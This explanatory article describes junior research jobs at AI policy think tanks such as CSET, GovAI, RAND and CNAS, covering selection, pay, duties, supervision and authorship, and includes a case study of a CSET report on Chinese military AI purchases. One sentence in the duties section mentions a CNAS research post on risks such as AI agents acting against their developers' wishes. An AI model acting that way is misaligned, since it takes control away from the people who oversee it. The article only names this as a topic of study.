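# Junior research jobs at AI policy think tanks as training for AI governance careers

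## What junior research jobs at AI policy think tanks are

A junior research job at an AI policy think tank is an early-career post that lasts from three months to about three years. The person in it helps produce research intended to influence what governments and companies do about artificial intelligence (AI). Titles vary. A research assistant supports the research and administration of a senior researcher or a programme. A research analyst does research and may publish it under their own name. Fellows range from recent graduates on short supervised projects to former officials with a staff. Four well-known employers are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), RAND, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Many people take these jobs as training for a post in government, a policy job at an AI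 company, or more senior research, and some of the employers offer them as training. It is harder to establish how much people learn in these jobs and how much of it is useful afterwards.

AI governance work uses laws, technical standards, company rules and agreements between states to steer how people develop and use AI. *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that research in this field includes designing specific policies, judging whether they could pass, doing technical studies and forecasting AI progress.

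### Three kinds of think tank

A think tank does research to inform or influence public policy. *The Fifth Estate* (2016), a scholarly book about think tanks, says they supply research, analysis and advice so that policymakers and the public can "make informed decisions about public policy issues". Their research is meant for people who have a decision to make, whereas academics could write the same paper without minding much whether a Senate staffer read it.

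*The changing world of think tanks* (Weaver, 1989) described three main models that writers on the subject still use. A "university without students" relies on academics and largely private funding to produce long studies, often books. A contract research organization answers specific questions for a paying client, usually a government agency. An advocacy tank starts from a position and tries to win people over to it.

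A think tank's model determines whom a junior employee's work has to satisfy. In a university without students, it is a senior scholar, so an assistant reads the literature, checks facts, perhaps manages the scholar's calendar, and learns how one expert approaches a problem. In a contract research organization, it is the client. RAND's *Bachelor's Level Research Assistant*, an advert for jobs starting in summer 2026, describes assistants collecting data and helping to draft in teams with political scientists, engineers and economists. Those who want national security work must be able to get a security clearance. Assistants there see a good deal of research method, applied to questions that someone else wrote. In an advocacy think tank, the work has to satisfy legislators and journalists, so junior employees probably spend more of the week shortening and repackaging research and arranging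 meetings. This is worse training for a researcher but could be better training for a legislative aide.

Think tanks also differ in their scholars' credentials. A 2011 essay from the Hudson Institute, itself a Washington think tank, found that 53% of scholars at institutions founded before 1960 had a PhD, compared with 23% at those founded between 1960 and 1980 and 13% at later ones. The older institutions are more often universities without students, so a graduate who joins one with only a bachelor's degree will probably need to leave for a doctorate before rising far. These figures are a rough guide at best, since they are 15 years old and predate every specialist AI think tank.

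Few organisations fit one model exactly. Weaver warned that each model has its own tensions and that mixing them is difficult. All four AI employers mix them to some degree.

### Four employers

CSET opened in January 2019 inside Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its founding grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), was $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large grant-maker with a long-standing interest in risks from AI. In 2021 CSET announced that a new agreement with its main funder had taken the total above $100 million. With this much funding, it doesn't need clients. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, its research agenda comes from questions that policymakers send in and gaps that its own staff notice. This makes it something close to a university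 without students, although it is part of a real university and advertises research assistant posts for people taking Georgetown master's degrees. Its main readers are national security policymakers in Washington.

Helen Toner, who has been at CSET since it began, has run it since September 2025. In July 2026 CSET's *Our Team* page listed 49 people, not counting non-resident fellows and affiliates. The two junior titles for people who are no longer students are research analyst and, on the data team, data research analyst. Four people on the July list held one of these titles, and nine held a senior version. In *Research Analysts*, an advert that closed the same month, CSET sought several more research analysts.

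GovAI, one of the oldest groups working on AI policy, started at Yale in 2016. It is now a US nonprofit with offices in London and Washington, and it writes for decision-makers in industry and government. GovAI describes itself as a think tank and 80,000 Hours lists it as a research nonprofit; both labels seem fair. It stands out because training people is one of its main products. According to its 2026 job advert, *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, more than 100 people take part in its fellowship programme each year. Each works as a seasonal fellow for three months with an expert supervisor. Washington takes two groups of about 20 a year. Not all of them are junior, since past groups have included Senate staffers and senior government officials.

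RAND is much older and larger than the other three. It began in 1946 as a research project at the Douglas Aircraft Company with a single client, the US Army Air Forces, and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It still does mostly contract research. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year, about 71% of it from federal agencies.

RAND's AI work is an exception to this pattern. Most of it happens in the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which RAND formed in October 2025 by merging its Technology and Security Policy Center with the Meselson Center, a group concerned with biological threats. Donors fund much of CAST's research, and RAND staff rather than clients initiate it. A junior researcher at CAST therefore works for an organisation famous for contract research but may seldom meet a client. Steph Guerra directs CAST, which has about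 75 full-time staff according to another 2026 RAND advert, *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*.

These organisations have close ties to one another. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, is now RAND's president and chief executive. Coefficient Giving is a donor to the RAND division that houses CAST and the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which recommends CSET, RAND and GovAI to job seekers. These ties don't make the advice wrong, but they do mean that career advisers' praise for these jobs is not entirely independent of the jobs' funders.

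RAND offers several junior posts, all of them temporary. Its research assistant posts last at most three years and cover RAND's work in general. In 2025, the centre that preceded the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) advertised for junior AI associates. One of those posts, described in RAND's *Technical AI Policy Associate*, was for a year, renewable for up to two more. The post in RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) has a three-year term and is junior by RAND's standards, but applicants with only a bachelor's degree need at least five years of relevant experience. The CAST fellowship is a better fit for someone nearer to graduation. Its listing, *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, invites candidates from undergraduates to people in mid-career and gives a typical length of six months, renewable up to three years.

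CNAS is a bipartisan nonprofit that works on defence and national security. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded it in 2007 and took senior posts in the Obama administration two years later, and it has been known as a route into government ever since. Its Technology and National Security Program aims to help US and allied policymakers "responsibly win and manage the great power competition with China" over important technologies. That aim gives the research more of a direction than an academic would like, though CNAS does not campaign for a party's programme. A 2026 advert, *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program*, describes a job in which the same person may write a paper, draft a grant application and arrange catering. The grant-writing suggests that the programme raises at least part of its money project by project. Only the associate role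 requires two years of full-time experience.

None of the four is an advocacy tank in Weaver's sense, so evidence about their junior staff may not apply well to places like the Heritage Foundation, which also employ people to work on AI policy.

| Employer | Junior title | Usual length | Degree and experience | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Research analyst | No fixed term advertised | Bachelor's and two years of research experience | Co-authored reports, data analysis, briefings |
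| GovAI | Seasonal fellow | Three months | Wide range of backgrounds | Research project of the fellow's choice |
| RAND | Research assistant | Up to three years | Bachelor's | Data, literature reviews, draft text for a team |
| RAND (CAST) | Fellow | Six months, renewable up to three years | Undergraduate to mid-career | Research with a RAND mentor |
| RAND (CAST) | AI policy resident | Three years, renewable | PhD, or master's and three years, or bachelor's and five | Policy briefs and research, sometimes as leader |
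| CNAS | Research assistant or associate | No fixed term advertised | Bachelor's; associates need two years' experience | Papers, op-eds, events |

### What makes a job an apprenticeship

CSET is the clearest case of an employer that set out to train people for other employers. About three years after it opened, its director at the time, Dewey Murdick, wrote that it had begun with two main goals, to produce good work that influences policy and to "prepare members of that team to go on to careers in policymaking themselves". The second goal also appears in an advert for research fellows, the rank that supervises analysts, which says that CSET encourages them to enter public service when the fellowship ends. Toner's letter at the front of CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) discusses research priorities but not staff careers, though this may mean little in a document written partly for donors.

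GovAI makes a similar promise for its fellowships, and CNAS's mission includes preparing future national security leaders. But an employer can sincerely want to train people and still be bad at it or too busy to do it, so the training has to be judged by a test that does not rely on the employer's intentions.

An apprentice learns a trade by practising it under someone who has mastered it. A research job counts as an apprenticeship if it offers real tasks, correction by an expert, growing responsibility, and a record that later employers recognise.

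A task is real if somebody would want the result even if nobody learned from doing it. A literature review for a published report is real in this sense, unlike a practice memo that only a tutor reads. To count as training, a real task must also be part of the work the person hopes to do later, so booking a caterer would not count. Someone who wants to run a senator's office may get more from organising a difficult roundtable than from cleaning a dataset, while the reverse would be true for a future analyst at an AI company.

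Correction means that an expert reads the work and finds its faults often enough to change the next draft. All four employers provide for this on paper. Analysts at CSET write under supervision and report to the head of a research area. CNAS's *Fellow / Senior Fellow, Technology and National Security Program* lists managing and mentoring junior staff among a fellow's duties. At GovAI, a supervisor comments on the research, and a research manager meets each fellow weekly and keeps the project on schedule. But an advert can only establish who reports to whom. Two assistants with the same job description may get very different amounts of correction, depending on whether the senior person is writing a book, raising money or travelling.

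A junior researcher's responsibility has grown if, by the end of the job, they are doing things nobody would have trusted them with at the start, such as running a project or briefing an official alone. A three-month fellowship leaves little time for this, although it may make the fellow responsible for a whole project from the first day. In longer jobs, growth depends a good deal on whether there is a more senior position to move into. Researchers at RAND typically move from associate to full to senior, and lead teams from the full level on. A research assistant with a bachelor's degree starts below associate level, on a fixed-term contract.

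The last condition concerns what the person can show afterwards. Nobody certifies policy researchers, so the nearest equivalents to a certificate are published work, a reference from a respected senior colleague, and the think tank's name on a CV. Employers differ most visibly over publication. CSET analysts co-author reports and junior staff at CNAS can write under their own names, whereas assistants at RAND "may have the opportunity to contribute to reports and articles". Anyone can look up work published under a person's name and judge it. The think tank's name is more ambiguous, because it may impress later employers mainly by showing that the person got through a hard selection. If that is why former staff get good jobs, their success is weak evidence that anyone trained them by correcting their drafts.

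## How applicants are chosen and who pays them

The value of a think tank's name on a CV depends partly on what its selection process measures. CSET and RAND ask junior applicants for work they have already done. CNAS starts with a cover letter and a CV, and GovAI relies heavily on its own tests.

### What each employer asks for

For its 2026 analyst jobs, CSET asked for a CV, a cover letter and a writing sample. The letter had to explain why the applicant wanted the job, which research area they would support and what qualified them. Applicants chose the sample, which had to be at least two pages long and could be a class paper. CSET mentions no later test or interview in the advert, and says on its careers page only that it will contact the people it takes forward. Presumably it interviews them, but an outsider can't tell how much the interview counts.

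A CV is good evidence that an applicant has the two years of research experience and the familiarity with a statistical language such as Python or R that CSET requires, but not of how well they did the research. The writing sample helps because it lets CSET see a finished argument. However, CSET can't tell from it how long the piece took, or how much of it came from a supervisor, an editor or an AI model. A class paper also may not show whether the applicant can keep policymakers reading, since its original reader was obliged to finish it.

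RAND asked for much the same from applicants for its technical AI policy associate jobs in 2025. Those who built models, or whose written work couldn't be freely shared, could send a summary, less than a page long, of something they had recently produced. Instead of asking for the usual cover letter, RAND set two prompts, which makes the answers easier to compare. It also counted personal blog posts as evidence of interest in the subject, so applicants could meet that requirement without having held a policy job.

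CNAS asks for the least at the start, only a cover letter and a CV, though it may request further materials and references. It forbids applicants to use AI tools to write or revise any of these, although it lists skill with AI tools among the preferred qualifications. The ban makes sense because the letter may be the only writing CNAS sees from an applicant before deciding whom to interview. But the ban is hard to enforce, so it mainly constrains honest applicants. Because current models can write a competent cover letter in seconds, the letter is weaker evidence of writing ability than it was a few years ago.

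GovAI has the most elaborate process of the four, at least in public. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* sets out three rounds:

1. Candidates send a written application. Those whom GovAI selects then take an automated test of abstract reasoning, which lasts about 20 minutes and determines who goes further.
2. In August, the remaining candidates do a paid work test from home.
3. In September, GovAI interviews the finalists remotely and checks their references. It sends decisions in October, for a fellowship that starts in January.

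The reasoning test is cheap and gives everyone the same task, regardless of where they studied. It doesn't measure policy knowledge or the ability to write clearly, and candidates who take it unsupervised could get help. The work test is closer to the job. Paying candidates to take it makes it easier for those who need the money to make time for it, but a single exercise won't show whether they can sustain a project for three months.

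GovAI uses the interview and references to assess what it calls team fit, which includes openness to feedback and a serious interest in using one's career to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI. Candidates probably benefit if the interviewers already know their referees. Selecting for this career interest favours people who were heading for AI governance anyway, which makes it harder to credit the fellowship when they later work in the field.

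An employer hiring an apprentice would find it most useful to know how much each applicant improves when an expert corrects their work. None of these adverts describes a direct test of that. Interviewers can ask applicants how they respond to feedback, and referees can describe it, but an employer that chooses the best finished writing will tend to choose people who need the least training.

### How hard it is to get in

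GovAI is the only one of the four that publishes figures detailed enough to work with. In an advert, it says it receives nearly 20,000 applications a year for about 100 fellowship places, which is about one place for every 200 applications (0.5%). But in a passage about the Washington fellowships in the same advert, GovAI gives an acceptance rate of 0.2%, or one in 500.

Washington may well be harder to get into than London, but that can't fully explain its 0.2% acceptance rate if the figures describe the same year. At that rate, Washington's 40 or so fellows a year would have come from about 20,000 applications, which is the total for the whole programme and would leave none for London. GovAI may have divided the number of Washington places by that total, or the 0.2% may come from one unusually crowded round.

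The gap could also come from people applying to several programmes. Besides the Washington fellowship, there are two London versions, described in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* and *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. Someone who applies to all three might count once in the total of 20,000 but three times when GovAI calculates a rate for each programme. If applicants applied to two and a half programmes on average, there would be 50,000 applications for 100 places, a rate of 0.2%. This is a guess, because GovAI doesn't explain its calculation.

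Neither percentage is an individual applicant's chance of getting in. If the 20,000 applications came from 10,000 people who each applied twice, about 1% of those people would get a place during the year. GovAI also has no degree requirement and welcomes undergraduates, so the total probably includes many people who had little chance. A strong candidate's odds must be better than one in 200, but how much better is unknown.

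The number of applications helps explain the automated test. At five minutes each, one person would need about 42 forty-hour weeks to read 20,000 applications. With so little time for each candidate, some good ones will be rejected in the first round for trivial reasons, so a first-round rejection is weak evidence about ability.

### Arriving with a salary already paid

Some junior researchers join a think tank through a placement fellowship, in which an outside funder pays them to work at a host organisation. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that opened in 2022, runs a prominent such fellowship for AI and other emerging technologies.

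Hosts like these schemes because most think tank programmes have more ideas than money to staff them. A programme director who hires an analyst at $75,000 has to raise that sum plus benefits, and probably raise it again the next year. For a Horizon fellow, the host provides a desk, some overhead and a supervisor's time. The director only has to decide whether the fellow would be useful for six months, rather than find the best of several hundred applicants, because Horizon has already done much of the screening.

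Supervising a junior fellow still takes staff time. New employees often need two or three months to settle in, which could be half of a fellow's first term, so hosts get much more in return for that time if the fellow stays for a second term.

*Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Binghamton University's copy of the call for the 2027 cohort, describes how junior fellows are selected and trained. They typically have less than three years of full-time experience and no PhD, and they can go only to think tanks. Horizon chooses them through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, and plans to make most offers by the end of November 2026. From January to March they train remotely and part-time in how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis, and then meet people who work in policy over a weekend in Washington.

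Matching takes place in April and May. Fellows decide which hosts to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Hosts can turn fellows down, but most fellows receive several offers, and Horizon reports that nearly all find a place. That placement rate covers only people Horizon has already selected, so it doesn't show an applicant's chance of becoming a fellow. Once the placement starts, Horizon pays the salary and the host directs the work.

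CSET has hosted several junior fellows. Adrian Thinnyun, who has a master's degree in computer science, spent a year there as a Horizon junior fellow and then became a data research analyst at CSET, according to a short MIT biography (*Adrian Thinnyun*). Thomas Woodside had co-authored two published machine learning papers before arriving as a junior fellow (Federation of American Scientists, *Thomas Woodside*). Matthew Burtell was also a junior fellow (Lawfare, *Matthew Burtell*). Given the size of CSET's grants, a shortage of money is a less convincing reason for it to take junior fellows. It may have been more interested in their technical skills and in a long trial before offering a permanent job. Three biographies are too few to show how often a placement leads to a job.

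Horizon's money comes from philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of US tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. The largest was $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which works closely with Coefficient Giving. Another $17.4 million came through National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which manage charitable accounts for other donors, so the filings may not show who chose to give the money. Grantable's list stops at 2024, so the individual donors behind the 2027 cohort are unclear. fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (June 2026) reports that Horizon takes money from foundations and individuals but not from governments or companies. Critics have objected to this kind of funding mainly when it supports fellows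 who work inside government.

### Pay

| Post | Pay | Other support | Permission to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET research analyst | $72,000–$80,000 a year | No relocation help | US work rights; no sponsorship |
| GovAI fellow, Washington | $21,000 for three months | Travel, weekday lunches | US work rights; no visas |
| GovAI fellow, London | £12,000 for three months | Travel, weekday lunches | GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa |
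| RAND technical AI policy associate (2025) | $47,100–$156,500 a year, over four grades | Standard benefits | US citizenship preferred, not required |
| CNAS research assistant or associate | Not stated in the advert | Standard benefits | US work rights |
| Horizon junior fellow | $78,000 a year | $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development, up to $3,000 for relocation | US work rights |

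The CSET figures are what the centre tells analysts to expect. A job-board listing, Georgetown University's *Research Analyst, Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)*, gives a much wider pay range, from $54,616 to $100,493, and lists three years of experience, while CSET's own page lists two. The listing refers applicants to CSET for details, so CSET's page is probably the safer guide.

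GovAI's Washington stipend is equivalent to $84,000 a year, slightly more than a CSET analyst can expect, but it lasts only twelve weeks. A Horizon junior fellow who doesn't get a second term earns $39,000 in salary over six months. The lowest of RAND's four grades paid between $47,100 and $68,100, and the bottom of that range would be a tight budget in Washington. A recent graduate would probably have started in that grade or the next one up.

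*2026 Horizon Fellowship* lists salaries of $75,000 for junior fellows and $113,000 for fellows. For the 2027 cohort, Horizon raised junior fellows' pay by 4%, to $78,000, and fellows' pay by 15%, to $130,000. The higher level requires roughly three years of relevant work or a PhD, and now pays $52,000 a year more than the junior level.

### Who can't take these jobs

Work permission is the firmest barrier. CSET, CNAS, Horizon and GovAI's Washington fellowship all require applicants to already have the right to work in the United States, which rules out many foreign graduates. GovAI sponsors US visas for the Washington fellowship's managers but not for its fellows. London is the clearest opening for people without permission to work in the US, though fellows may have to wait for their visa in the country where they applied. In its 2025 advert, RAND didn't require citizenship but preferred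 applicants eligible for a security clearance, which only US citizens can get.

Location requirements are less strict. Horizon and CNAS expect people to live in or near Washington, and GovAI wants its fellows in the office. CSET allows some work from home but won't pay for a move. RAND was the most flexible. It offered a choice of five cities and was open to discussing fully remote work, though it strongly preferred Washington.

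For many people, the timing of the pay matters more than the amount. Someone who gives up a job and a flat for a GovAI fellowship in January needs a new income by mid-April, which is easier with savings or parents who can help. GovAI invites people to ask for an adjustment if the pay is a problem, and it may offer part-time places to people who already work in Washington on related matters. Horizon's applicants wait many months to be paid. The deadline for the 2027 fellowship was in August 2026, and salaries typically start the following summer, though fellows can keep another job during the training.

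La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertises a separate Horizon programme that helps final-year undergraduates look for work and can fund a few months of an internship for those who can't find a paid job straight after university.

Applicants need a writing record, but none of these employers requires a publication, and most students have a class paper they could send to CSET. CSET's requirement of two years of research experience is the bigger obstacle, since new graduates rarely have that much unless they worked as researchers while studying. They have a better chance as assistants at CNAS, or with Horizon, which accepts coursework and "deep self-study" as evidence of expertise. GovAI's work test lets people with a thin CV show what they can do, if they get through the first round.

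## What research assistants and analysts do, and what they learn

New hires working on AI and national security can have very different tasks depending on their employer. One may spend a day cleaning a dataset while another follows up on invitations to a dinner. Job adverts give a fair idea of the mix of tasks, but not of how long each one takes.

### The duties employers list

In 2021, people with experience of Washington policy work collected about 100 job postings from 15 think tanks. They chose postings to show the range of jobs, so the collection doesn't show how common any duty was. It does show what such jobs looked like before AI tools could write and code well. One posting, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, was for a research associate who would do research and also answer a senior fellow's phone, book travel, track a budget, prepare reimbursement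 vouchers and help with social media.

The current job at CNAS is similar. Only five of about 30 duties are listed under research and analysis, and one of those is running roundtables, workshops and dinners. The assistant also keeps project budgets, plans itineraries for research trips abroad, maintains web pages, edits colleagues' papers and helps interview interns. An earlier CNAS advert, online in August 2025, was for a three-year post on risks from advanced AI, such as AI systems helping with biological weapons or AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. Even the lead assistant on that project had to arrange travel and compile expense reports.

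CSET asks its research analysts to do much more research. They review literature, build and analyse datasets, conduct interviews, and summarise Washington events for colleagues after attending them. They also help prepare and deliver briefings for policymakers. The advert has one line on fundraising and none on scheduling, though its list of duties ends with "additional duties as assigned".

At RAND, an assistant's work depends on their degree. RAND wants assistants with technical degrees to merge data, run regressions, write programs and support simulations. The qualitative version of the job adds site visits and survey design. Assistants in both versions take notes and prepare drafts. Neither version includes events or grant reports, presumably because an organisation with about 2,000 people has other staff for those. The technical AI policy associates RAND sought in 2025 needed only a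 bachelor's degree, yet they might build forecasts about AI chips and export controls and brief decision-makers on the results.

| Duty | CSET research analyst | CNAS assistant or associate | RAND research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature reviews | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Datasets | Builds and analyses them | Not listed | Collects, merges and analyses data |
| Drafting | Co-authored publications | Papers, op-eds, web text | Draft documents and presentations |
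| Briefing | Helps prepare and deliver briefings | Public events, journalists | Prepares presentations |
| Events | Attends and summarises | Plans agendas, speakers, catering | Not listed |
| Scheduling | Not listed | Meetings and travel itineraries | Coordinates work within the team |
| Grants | Supports proposals and reports | Drafts proposals and reports | Not listed |

An article on the British website Smart Thinking, by someone who moved from academia into think tanks, is gloomier than the CSET and RAND columns. The writer thinks that almost nobody in a full-time think tank job spends more than half their time on research, and that most entry-level jobs lean heavily towards administration. This is one practitioner's impression of the whole sector, not based on time records, and CSET and RAND may well be exceptions. Applicants would still do well to ask a current assistant what they did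 last week.

Assistants do learn from administrative work. Keeping a budget and drafting a grant report teaches them how to keep a research programme funded, which takes up a good deal of many senior researchers' time. They also learn who the experts are by inviting 40 of them to a roundtable. But they have to keep organising roundtables even though they probably learn much less from the tenth than from the second.

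### One report, from records to public event

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) is an example of the projects that train people in research-heavy jobs. It investigated what AI the Chinese military was already buying, when most analysts were concentrating on what the military hoped to do in future. Ryan Fedasiuk, the first-named author, was a research analyst at CSET. He worked with two specialists there, Jennifer Melot, a senior software engineer, and Ben Murphy, who managed translations.

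**Collecting.** The team worked from 66,207 procurement notices that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. They concentrated on 18,354 public contract awards, for goods ranging from toilet seats to combat drones, because an award is better evidence of what a unit will get than a request for bids, which shows what it wants. An analyst doing this work learns to match a source to a question and to keep in mind what the source leaves out. About 16,000 of the notices were confidential or secret and gave few details, and the team thought that the most expensive AI projects were probably classified.

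**Translating and searching.** Next they searched the award titles for 14 terms, all in Chinese except the abbreviation "AI", and got 523 hits. Knowing the terms' dictionary meanings was not enough to tell which contracts involved AI. The Chinese word for "learning" matched machine learning contracts but also military education, and "automatic" matched drilling equipment. Nearly all the vehicle contracts called the vehicle "intelligent", which left it unclear whether it used machine learning. This step trains people to read sources in the original language and to be suspicious of labels that sellers have an interest in using.

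In this kind of research, **coding** means putting each item into a category according to a rule. Fedasiuk and colleagues read the 523 contracts and threw out 180 that had no clear connection to AI. Off-the-shelf drones and intelligent weather monitoring counted as AI, but drone wing parts and "intelligent welding systems" didn't. They sorted the remaining 343 by use, including 121 for autonomous vehicles, 63 for intelligence and surveillance, and 38 for maintenance and logistics. They also recorded the supplier, end user and price wherever a notice gave them. The hard part is writing a rule that another person could follow and applying it consistently across hundreds of contracts.

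The researchers then checked their contract labels using Elicit, an AI research assistant, which learned from some of the labels and predicted the others. Its predictions matched theirs in 50% of cases. One researcher reviewed the disagreements, changed some of the labels and ran Elicit again, and agreement rose to 62%. The rise is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the researcher had seen Elicit's answers before changing the labels. Having a second person label the contracts without seeing the first set of labels would have been a better test. Even so, reviewing the disagreements makes an analyst justify or change each disputed label.

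**Estimating.** The 343 AI contracts made up 1.9% of the public awards. China was spending about $86 billion a year on military equipment, and the report applied the same share to that sum to estimate that the military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The contracts with a listed price added up to only about $49 million. The method assumes that AI contracts are about as large as other equipment contracts. If they are smaller, $1.6 billion could be too high. The report treats the figure as a minimum because it leaves out classified projects and much research spending. Building an estimate like this probably helps an analyst ask better questions about other estimates.

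**Review.** Two people advised on the method and read several drafts, three more reviewed the report in full, and another 18, including CSET's director, commented on its style and content. Very few class papers get that much attention. The report still gives three different totals for the public notices (49,493, 49,913 and 45,868), and only 49,913 produces the overall total of 66,207 when added to the classified ones. This doesn't affect the main findings, but it shows that someone needs to redo the sums however many people read the drafts. CSET put the contract data online, so outsiders can redo them too.

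Presenting research trains an analyst to cut a year's work to a few sentences and to find a reason why people should read them this week. Fedasiuk discussed the study's findings at a public event with Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (CSET's *Deconstructing China's Vision for the Future of Warfare*). The policy message, which was easier to explain than the coding, was that only 8% of the 273 suppliers in the study appeared on US sanctions or export control lists. CSET reports that he made this point to *The Washington Post* in December 2021 and added that the gaps in the controls would be hard to close. *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, an opinion piece that appears to come from the same project, begins with a Pentagon report from the week before.

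Speaking at a public event is easier than privately briefing officials who must make a decision, but some CSET analysts did face harder audiences. Will Hunt, also a research analyst, testified to a congressional subcommittee about the chip industry.

*Harnessed Lightning* is a favourable example. The team had a large dataset, a translation manager and a funder who didn't need results by the end of the quarter. Fedasiuk had already worked at four other policy organisations and published in *Foreign Policy*, and he was taking a master's degree at Georgetown, where he was also studying Chinese, so it is hard to say how much of the skill in the report he acquired at CSET. The report also attributes most of the coding to "the authors" together, so a reader can't tell how many of the contracts he read himself.

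### How CSET analysts get feedback

Analysts at CSET probably get most of their correction from their supervisors. In a 2024 advert for a research fellow, CSET made the fellow responsible for coaching junior researchers and editing their drafts for method, tone and consistency with the centre's other work. This is the form of correction closest to an apprenticeship, because the fellow is also responsible for the research area the report belongs to.

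Analysts also get feedback from one another. CSET runs a "triweekly" meeting called Cool Casual Conversations, where two analysts each get 45 minutes to present unfinished research and ask for comments. If triweekly means every third week, there are about 35 slots a year, enough for each of the 13 research analysts and senior analysts (including data analysts) on the July 2026 staff list to have two or three. The main attraction is getting comments early. An analyst has much less work to redo if a colleague notices in month two that a search term is returning results about drilling equipment than if a reviewer notices in month ten.

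At the monthly Research Analyst Roundtable, early-career staff from CSET's analysis and data teams talk about their projects, their plans and life at the centre, in what CSET calls a "judgment-free" setting. It is probably a better place than a supervisor's office to admit that a project is going badly. Early-career staff also host informal question-and-answer sessions with senior fellows, where they can get to know senior people who don't manage them.

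CSET Reads began because staff were frustrated by a growing pile of technical papers they had no time to read. Each week a volunteer reads one and presents it to the others. Most of the readings are technical research, but the group has also discussed draft laws and government memos. The presenter learns the most because they have to understand the paper well enough to answer questions about it, while listeners mainly learn whether it is worth reading.

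CSET offers introductory sessions called "Policy 101" and "Military 101", as well as writing and data workshops. A session can explain how a bill becomes law or how the armed forces are organised, but it is less likely to teach process knowledge, meaning who decides what in government, under which powers and at what point in the cycle. Much of that depends on who holds which post this year, so analysts have to keep learning it from briefings, events and colleagues who have worked in government.

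CSET wrote this account of itself to attract staff and didn't include how many people attend the meetings or whether their work improves. The meetings also depend on volunteers with time to spare. Still, few of these arrangements cost much, and a smaller think tank could copy most of them. An applicant comparing employers could reasonably ask when junior staff last presented unfinished work, and to whom.

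### Whose name goes on the work

CSET says its analysts are often first authors on its reports. Even temporary student staff can get credit. Cindy Martinez, a semester research analyst while taking a master's degree, co-wrote a report on the demand for people with skills in both AI and cybersecurity and published an op-ed. Darrin Gladman held the same title but had a more typical assistant's job, supporting a senior fellow with data analysis, literature reviews and charts (CSET).

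RAND promises less on authorship. Its technical assistants "may have the opportunity to co-author reports and journal articles" (RAND), whereas its qualitative assistants may only "contribute to" them. The difference in wording could be unintentional. In either job, an assistant could spend three years on good research and leave with little to show the next employer.

Elsewhere, some interns and assistants mainly write texts that a senior scholar publishes as sole author. This arrangement can still benefit the junior. One research assistant to a senior researcher, in an anonymous interview, was sure that the job had taught him more than a PhD would have. The researcher needed his literature reviews for their own work, and so had every reason to read them closely and correct them quickly. If he had been running a separate project, he expected that the researcher would only have looked it over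 and graded it. He disliked having no public work under his own name and no practice at starting from a blank page.

Another assistant, in a university economics group, replied that the quality of such a job depends above all on the supervisor. This assistant thought that bad supervisors are common in academia and hard to spot before accepting the job. The two accounts are compatible, though they come from only two people. A senior researcher who depends on a junior's draft has a reason to correct it, but may do so badly or unkindly.

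Co-authorship seems the best arrangement for most juniors. The senior author has a reason to correct the draft because their own reputation is at stake, and the junior leaves with a publication. But later employers can't tell who did what. A junior with several joint papers would benefit from writing one short piece alone, even if it is only a blog post, and from a reference that describes their part in the joint papers.

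### What these jobs train badly

Junior researchers get little practice at choosing their own research questions. CSET expected its research fellow to develop, propose and lead projects, while analysts work with fellows and others to develop and carry out proposals. A more recent CSET advert, *Frontier AI Research Lead*, also assigns proposing and leading projects to the senior post. In RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist*, the resident helps to shape the research agenda, but the post isn't open to people fresh from a bachelor's degree. RAND's technical associates had some freedom to match projects to their own interests, but much less than they would need to set the question themselves.

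Senior staff have good reasons to choose the research questions themselves. A bad question can waste a year of several people's time, and most people who are new to policy don't know which questions officials already consider settled. But choosing well is a separate skill, which requires judging whether the data exist, whether anyone would act differently on the answer, and whether the answer will arrive in time. Assistants usually see only the questions that passed these tests. They would learn more if they also saw which proposals senior staff turned down, and why. A fellowship in which each person designs a project gives more practice at choosing questions, though over only a few months.

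CSET's data research analysts have somewhat more independence. The 2025 job advert *Data Research Analyst* gives them ownership of quantitative projects, including choosing data sources and methods and reviewing code. CSET asks for at least three years of relevant work experience. Choosing methods is a good step towards choosing research questions, but an analyst can become very good at it without ever being responsible for the question.

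Analysts also get little practice at managing people. CSET leaves most supervision to its fellows. Juniors at CNAS get somewhat more practice, since they mentor colleagues and sit in on hiring interviews. Coordinating an event with outside speakers is also a kind of management.

Another gap in the training is speed. *Harnessed Lightning* came out in October 2021, but its last record dates from December 2020. A careful study can take that long, but an official who needs advice before a meeting can't wait for it. RAND lists analysis on short deadlines among the duties of its residents, but not of its research assistants. CNAS juniors can practise working fast by writing short commentaries on the news, so their job may be better training for this kind of writing, even though it involves the most catering.

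### AI tools and the tasks on which juniors learned

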